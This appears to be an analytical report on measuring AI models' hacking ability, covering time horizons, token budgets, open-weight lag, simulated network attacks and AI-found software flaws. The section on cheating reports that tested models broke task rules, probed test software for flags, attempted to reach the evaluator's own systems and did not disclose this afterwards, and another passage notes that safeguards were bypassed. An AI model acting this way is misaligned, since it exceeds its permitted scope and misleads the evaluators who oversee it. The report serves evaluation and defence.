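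Scoring these tasks takes no judgement, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't, and it has almost no chance of guessing it. Two researchers working years apart would give the same run the same score, which isn't true of a written plan for a biology experiment. This makes the tasks especially good for tracking change. They are a weaker guide to what an attacker could do, because someone built a weakness into each practice system, and the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

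The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. AISI reports that in late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later, the best models succeeded at them half the time, and one model had completed an expert-level task.

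### How researchers estimate a time horizon

A percentage score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test, so it is difficult to say what a rise from 40% to 60% means. A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task instead. METR developed the method for software work, and AISI applies it to hacking in four steps:

1. Human experts do the tasks, and researchers record how long they take. AISI has timed people on over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest.
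2. A model attempts every task within a fixed computing budget.
3. Researchers fit a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
4. They choose a success rate, usually 50% or 80%, and read off the task length at which the curve crosses it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. This means it would succeed four times out of five at tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's. The model would still fail some short tasks, because models struggle with some things that people do quickly, though they easily do others that people find hard.

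A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen to define it. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long. If it solves half of all one-hour tasks, it will solve two-thirds of half-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is then one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

AISI measures the speed of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of 8 months means about 2.8-fold growth a year, and 4.7 months means about 5.9-fold. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day would take about five doublings, or a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

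### From eight months to less than five

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and called this an upper bound. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate and models released since late 2024. That was when developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which work step by step before answering.

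Progress may not have sped up that much between November and February, because the earlier trend went back to early 2023 and included a slower period that the later one left out. The newer estimate is also based on few models, though leaving out any one of them still gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks. The study followed models from GPT-2, whose horizon was about 30 seconds in 2019, to the leading models of early 2026, whose horizon was about three hours. METR's tasks are in software engineering, which overlaps with hacking but is broader.

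| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, back to 2019 (Lyptus Research) | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Hacking, made in November 2025 (AISI) | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Hacking, since 2024 (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Hacking, since late 2024 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software, since late 2024 (AISI, from METR's results) | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

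In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### A jump and a ceiling in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra was another large improvement. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to compare it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. These systems have no planted flaws, so a model may have to find a previously unknown one.

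GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On easy challenges the newer model's success rate was 63%, against 14% for the older one. On medium ones it was 30% against 15%, and on hard ones 39% against 17%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, so this suggests people aren't very good at predicting what a model will find hard. The same problem affects time horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

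The elite result is evidence of a ceiling, but it doesn't show how firm that ceiling is. If the percentages refer to the same solved challenges as the totals, at most about 30 of the 226 challenges were elite. A model that could solve one elite challenge in 20 on average would still have about a one in five chance of failing all 30.

Irregular also tested both models on longer scenarios with several stages, where average success rose from 27% to 59%. On shorter tasks the older model was already so good that there was little room for improvement, except in evasion (getting past defences unnoticed), where the two models scored 51% and 52%. If this reflects a general weakness, the newer model is much better at breaking in than at staying hidden, which would favour organisations that watch their networks closely. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems,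 but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Larger budgets produce higher scores

Models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and every step of a task uses some. Testers usually limit the number of tokens to keep costs down and make results comparable. AISI's doubling times come from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, too few to show much of what recent models can do.

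In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which tested models with much higher token limits than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models gained less, because they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes.

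Even at 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model succeeds once in ten tries at $60 each, a success costs $600. Many attackers could afford that, so a test that stops at a few dollars may make a model look safer than it is.

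AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, explains why the token limit distorts time horizons in particular. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those failures make the model's horizon look shorter. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best models at that time from about two hours to about 14. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon similarly rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

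The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year before the July study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Each doubling would then take about five-eighths as long, which would shorten February's figure of 4.7 months to roughly three. The conversion is rough because the 4.7 months came from an earlier set of models, but it is the best available update, and it suggests that the official doubling time was too long for anyone willing to use more tokens on each attempt.

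AISI kept the low limit because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for researchers to calculate a horizon. The low-budget figures are still useful for comparing models over time, but the high-budget ones are more relevant to what a determined attacker could do.

Extra computing does not help with every task. On a set of health questions, AISI found that models stopped improving within their usual budget. It thinks larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, and hacking is a good example because an attempted attack on a practice system either works or fails. Progress is also less smooth than average scores show, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

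### Models try to cheat

A model that is good at breaking into systems may cheat on a hacking test by attacking a system that is off limits. Each AISI task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts it as cheating when a model breaks those rules or takes a shortcut outside the task. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the test software for the flag.

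All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be higher, because the AI model AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some.

In one case AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says no damage occurred, but the attempt might have worked against less secure systems.

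Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because models did not consistently disclose what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated.

AISI staff therefore read the records of runs before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published score. If they had missed all such cheating, the error could be large. A model that honestly solves 66% of tasks of a certain length would appear to solve 80% if it also cheated successfully on another 14%. On the illustrative curve described earlier, that would double its measured 80% horizon.

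Cheating is unlikely to explain the upward trend in scores. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and a roughly constant rate of cheating can't produce repeated doublings. Cheating is a greater threat to individual results, especially when testers are in a hurry. It significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. More capable models may also get better at cheating undetected, which would make future trends harder to trust.

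### Too few long tasks

AISI's hacking tasks are becoming saturated, like some of the biology tests. In May 2026, the longest took an expert about 12 hours, and only six took more than eight. Even with the low token limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the limit.

AISI's July estimate of 14 hours seems to extend the curve past the longest task any model had attempted. The models of spring 2026 clearly beat the earlier trend, but the size of the margin is much less certain.

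With only six long tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on each one. If two of them suited AI models unusually well, the estimated horizon would be too long. AISI had timed only a few people on these tasks, and other experts might have been much faster or slower.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because experts have to spend days completing each one. Irregular avoids part of the problem by using real products, since a well-defended product can be hard enough for any current model without anyone designing it as a test. But products change, so testers can only compare models fairly on the same versions, as Irregular did. AISI is building harder tests too, mostly simulations of whole networks with active defences.

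### How far open-weight models trail

These results are mostly for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well as the best open-weight model and counting the months between them.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on self-contained tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks.

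That month AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On a test of writing exploits for known flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

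In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The lag had not necessarily grown since July, because its measured length depends on when the counting stops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on general ability when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. AISI's study counted from one release date to another, while Epoch AI's newsletter describes its figure as the lag "today", which will usually be longer.

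Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, probably because hacking depends on long chains of steps, where small weaknesses add up, and because some developers limit this skill on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

Despite that, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5, a gap within the earlier range.

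### How long limits on access can help

A developer can keep most people from using a dangerous model by restricting access to it, but can't stop other companies from building a similar one. Suppose a company limits a new model to trusted defenders on 1 January and open-weight models are five months behind. Around 1 June, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable, without effective safeguards. The restriction still gives defenders five months to find and fix weaknesses with a tool that most attackers lack.

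Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trailed it by four to seven months, defenders had a head start until some time between August and November. It had probably run out by November, since an open-weight model matched the later Mythos 5 that month.

The lag is only a guide to how long this period lasts. Defenders get more time if a developer gives them a model before its public release, and less if someone steals the model or attackers get past its safeguards. By late 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

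Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That seems too strong, given how far Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models a month later. A delay of a few months helps a software company that can write and distribute a fix in weeks. It helps a hospital or factory much less if it has equipment it replaces once a decade, and Uren's conclusion is closer to the truth for such organisations.

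The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model can. If they double every three months, the same lag leaves it at 20% to 40%. Faster progress would therefore give defenders with access to the best models a larger advantage, but no more time before attackers reached the same level.

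Open-weight models can also make hacking much cheaper. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another, somewhat less capable Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with the closed models, which could partly make up for a lower success rate.

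The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their best models closed, the measured lag would grow even if those models were improving as fast as before. Limits on access would then hold back most criminals for longer, but not the companies themselves or a government that could obtain their models.

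## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Someone who breaks into a company's network usually has to take over several computers in turn, using what they find on one to reach the next. Self-contained hacking tasks don't test this, because each one ends when the model finds a single flag. Testers therefore also use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

In these tests, the model gets a goal and a starting point but no instructions. It has to plan, decide what to try first, keep track of what it has found over many hours, and recover when something goes wrong. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the company's test of this kind, models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix their own errors.

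In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time but completed AISI's main cyber range in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A range can also include defences. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI had stopped relying on public hacking puzzles and begun building its own ranges partly because the puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly. Twenty-one months later, AISI's hardest range still had no security team to respond to an attack.

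### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The main range in April was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from a first look at the network to a complete takeover, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has weak defences, and AISI planted a route through it. The model starts with access to the network but no login details.

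Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and at a success rate of three in ten, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one.

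OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, but in May AISI put the figure at three of ten. AISI didn't explain the change, but its own later count is the better one to use.

By May AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance more than one time in three, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. A small gain in reliability could also explain the gap. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six.

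The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. The earlier version had got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office computing, so AISI pointed out that its failure didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI concluded that an update to an existing model can be enough to change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do.

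Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI used to estimate doubling times. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so it would probably have completed more attempts with a higher one.

The number of steps a model completes doesn't always show why it stopped. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI said such results can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters because better software around the model might fix the planning problem, and anyone can add such software to an open-weight model.

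AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy was AISI's first published test of models on a network that its builders had tried to secure. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC checked the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The builders worked through how someone might attack the network and followed many standard defensive practices, such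 as separating the research systems from the rest of the company and putting automatic protection on the computers.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model could find and use a route through a network where nobody had planted one. A planted route guarantees that a solution exists, and the designers know roughly what it requires. Without a planted route, a model can succeed only by finding one the designers missed.

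AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. They started without login details or internet access and had no hints or human help.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2026 | July | September | November |
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
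| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a success | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a fault in the test infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra, released only about two months after GPT-6 Astra, needed little more than a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's headline uses this time, but the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also criticises coverage claiming that the model did in five hours what took people five months. People took five months to build the network, and a human attacker might need much more or much less time to break into it.

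AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days (96 hours), from 10 to 13 November. Its 12 runs would have taken at least 124 hours one after another, even if the faster half had all matched the quickest run, so AISI must have run several copies at once. An attacker could likewise run copies against several companies at once.

### Original research by the models

AISI says that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that they combined what they had learned from different systems. AISI had never seen models do this in its ranges.

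The test may explain part of the change, since a model has less reason to do original research when it can follow a planted route using known methods. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked the same network, so the ability to do such research well enough to succeed seems fairly new.

The result contrasts with what OpenAI found in biology, where two experts thought GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. The comparison is loose, because the experts kept their prompts short, while the model could work on Zero Energy for many hours. Feedback may also explain some of the difference. A model attacking a network can see at once whether an idea worked and try another, but someone has to run an experiment to test a model's new idea in biology. If so, originality in hacking is weak evidence that models will soon be original in designing weapons.

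### What switching off the safeguards changes

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work and extra checks on people who want broader access.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results, obtained with safeguards switched off, do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The results do not, however, overstate what the models could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole a model, and they show what anyone might be able to do once an open-weight model reaches the same level. Switching the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring ability, but AISI would need a different test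 to measure how well the safeguards work.

### Why the missing defenders matter most

Zero Energy's automatic protection could block some actions, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. A model could therefore carry on after an action that would have exposed it in a real company. A real security team could disconnect a computer, reset passwords or isolate the research systems, and the model might have to start again.

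This makes the result look stronger than it would be in a real attack on a well-monitored company. Original research probably makes the problem worse for an attacker, because any of its many failed experiments might draw attention. KBY Technologies reported that the NCSC also expected such attacks to be detectable.

The running times roughly indicate how quickly defenders would have to act. A company that watches its network around the clock would have most of a day to notice a 15.4-hour attack. But if a company's security staff go home at six on Friday evening and nobody is on call, an attack that began then would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run would finish by early Sunday afternoon. Such a company is in much the same position as Zero Energy, even if its alarms record the attack.

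It's also possible that the models would do well against defenders. They had little reason to hide in Zero Energy, so their behaviour there doesn't show how quietly they could work, and being careful might only slow them down. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include active defenders, and its findings suggest another reason to include them. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in the same system. A security team that removes an intruder but leaves the damage in place might therefore make things easier for the next one.

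### The mistake that gave the models a head start

A setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more access to its internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a hardened network from the outside.

The rest of the attack is still realistic, because many real attacks reach this point. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, explain that defenders now accept that attackers will get in, so they try to limit what attackers can do next. Organisations test these defences with exercises that assume a breach has already happened. AISI's earlier ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access, so the mistake makes Zero Energy more like them and doesn't give the Astra models an unfair advantage over the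 models that attacked The Last Ones.

The mistake weakens the claim that the models beat a hardened network, because one of the network's layers of defense did not work as its designers believed. Real networks contain mistakes too, often more than a network that experts have just spent five months securing. But an attacker can't count on finding a mistake this useful.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the best evidence that the favourable conditions don't explain the whole result. It attacked the same flawed network, also with its safeguards off and nobody watching, but failed every attempt. AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the newer models may be faster and more persistent at the same kind of work rather than capable of something new.

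### Other differences from a real company

Two other features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a fully maintained network. Its systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well on simulated computers. Neither weakness is unusual in a real company, but an organisation that installs updates within hours, as the NCSC now advises, would be a harder target.

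Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services, real users or clutter from old equipment. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network. A larger network takes longer to search but contains more mistakes to exploit. Real users can give away passwords but can also notice that something is wrong. AISI says that networks without cloud services are unusual today, so success on this one may not carry over to a company that depends on the cloud.

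Other limits made the models look weaker than they are. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on a network like Zero Energy, but it would be misleading if applied to a company with an alert security team, where their chances could be well below 12 out of 12.

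### Twelve attacks on the same network

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same network, with the same mistakes in it. To estimate what share of companies is vulnerable, AISI would have to test the model on many networks built by different people.

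The AI-assisted attacks that organisations report are much less inventive. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more such attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models. The attacks exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't have got elsewhere. The best models can do original research in a simulated network, but attackers mostly use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. Many organisations would probably be safer if they fixed these weaknesses first, even if they couldn't stop the kind of attack that succeeded in Zero Energy.

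Defenders could use the same ability to test their own networks. Happe and Cito note that high costs keep organisations from running assumed-breach exercises regularly, and that small firms and charities often can't afford human testers at all. Almost any of them could afford the model itself, at $168 for a successful run. They would still need someone to supervise it, since it could easily break something on a live network, and someone to fix the weaknesses it found.

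### The tests AISI plans next

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, and it sees no sign that progress is slowing. It describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say exactly how much harder, so results on the two ranges can't be used to measure the rate of progress.

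The next version of Zero Energy will test models separately from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside it. If models succeed from the inside but fail from the outside, the setup error was probably essential to the December result, and companies would have good reason to concentrate on their outer defences. AISI also plans to test other developers' models. Until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's.

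The bigger gap is the lack of active defenders. In April AISI planned ranges with hardened systems, active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy had hardened systems but no team monitoring the network and responding. A range with such a team would be the most useful next test, because much of the current advice to companies assumes they can detect an intruder in time to act. That advice would need to change if GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in nearly every run. If it succeeded in only one or two, companies would know that paying people to watch the network works, though an attacker could still afford to keep trying at $168 an attempt.

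## Security flaws found in real software

AISI built Zero Energy as a test, so breaking into it harmed nobody. Models now find flaws in the browsers, operating systems and other software that people use every day. Nobody planted these flaws, and experienced programmers missed some of them for decades, so finding one is strong evidence of skill. Researchers can also track whether a flaw is fixed or used in attacks, because software makers publish fixes and security firms record which flaws attackers use.

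### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic said that the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

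Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and worried that some would be less careful with them. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access to the model, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company also promised up to $100 million in free use.

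Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In August, the company put a successor, Claude Mythos 5, into its code-scanning product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

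Anthropic reported that by late May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to install the fixes.

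### How much better Mythos Preview was

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Three days later, Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reached a different conclusion on each.

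To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The tests included AISI's cyber ranges, where AISI had seen a significant improvement. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached this level around November. The 90% interval is three to 13 months, so there was clearly a jump, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

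Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI attributed this partly to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which did score about the same as GPT-5.5. Scores on several of the tests were also close to the maximum, so those tests could not measure how far ahead the April version was.

Epoch AI could not measure skill at finding flaws in source code the same way, because every test of it was saturated, so it looked at the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. But these organisations had also begun to search much harder, and Anthropic paid for much of the searching. A company that spends ten times as much on searching might find 3.6 times as many flaws even if its new model is no better than the old one.

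The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model found more than earlier AI tools had. But people had audited the code heavily before those tools checked it, so the result could mean either that the model was no better than the earlier tools or that there was little left to find.

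The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This does not show that the small models are as good as Anthropic's, since recognising a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already picked out may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms could make a big practical difference, because people have to check what a model reports. Schneier was therefore probably too dismissive, but he was right that the press had accepted a claim the evidence didn't establish.

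### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

Most publicly known flaws get an identifier in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities has also grown quickly within the year. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 in the first eight months. If its method is comparable with that of the November counts, about 16,000 a month have been disclosed since the end of August.

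Software makers are also fixing more flaws. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number of its own fixes to keep growing for some time.

A flaw exists from the day someone writes the faulty code, and recording it shows only that somebody looked, so the increase in recorded flaws does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 increase to searches with AI. The count has also risen because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE identifiers.

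Very little of the increase comes directly from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits the company with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other people and firms, searching code with AI tools, found most of the flaws.

The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure of danger than the total number of flaws. VulnCheck puts the share that attackers use at about 1.4% and says it has been stable. Because the total has doubled, the number used has doubled too, to roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate this share because more organizations can now issue identifiers for flaws, which affects only the total.

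Google's figures don't have that problem. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Its numbers are much lower than VulnCheck's, presumably because it uses a narrower definition, but they also suggest that attackers are using more flaws than before. This doesn't necessarily mean that there were more attacks, because attackers can use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands.

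A rise in reports of flaws can also create danger, because when a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old version with the new one and work out what was wrong. Google found that attackers are getting better at using AI for this, and said they may find it easier or more efficient than looking for zero-days. The fix makes users safer if they install it promptly, but until they do, they have a weakness that many more people know about.

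### From a reported flaw to a fix

Project Glasswing's most visible results are in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself. Few findings had reached the last stage as of 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

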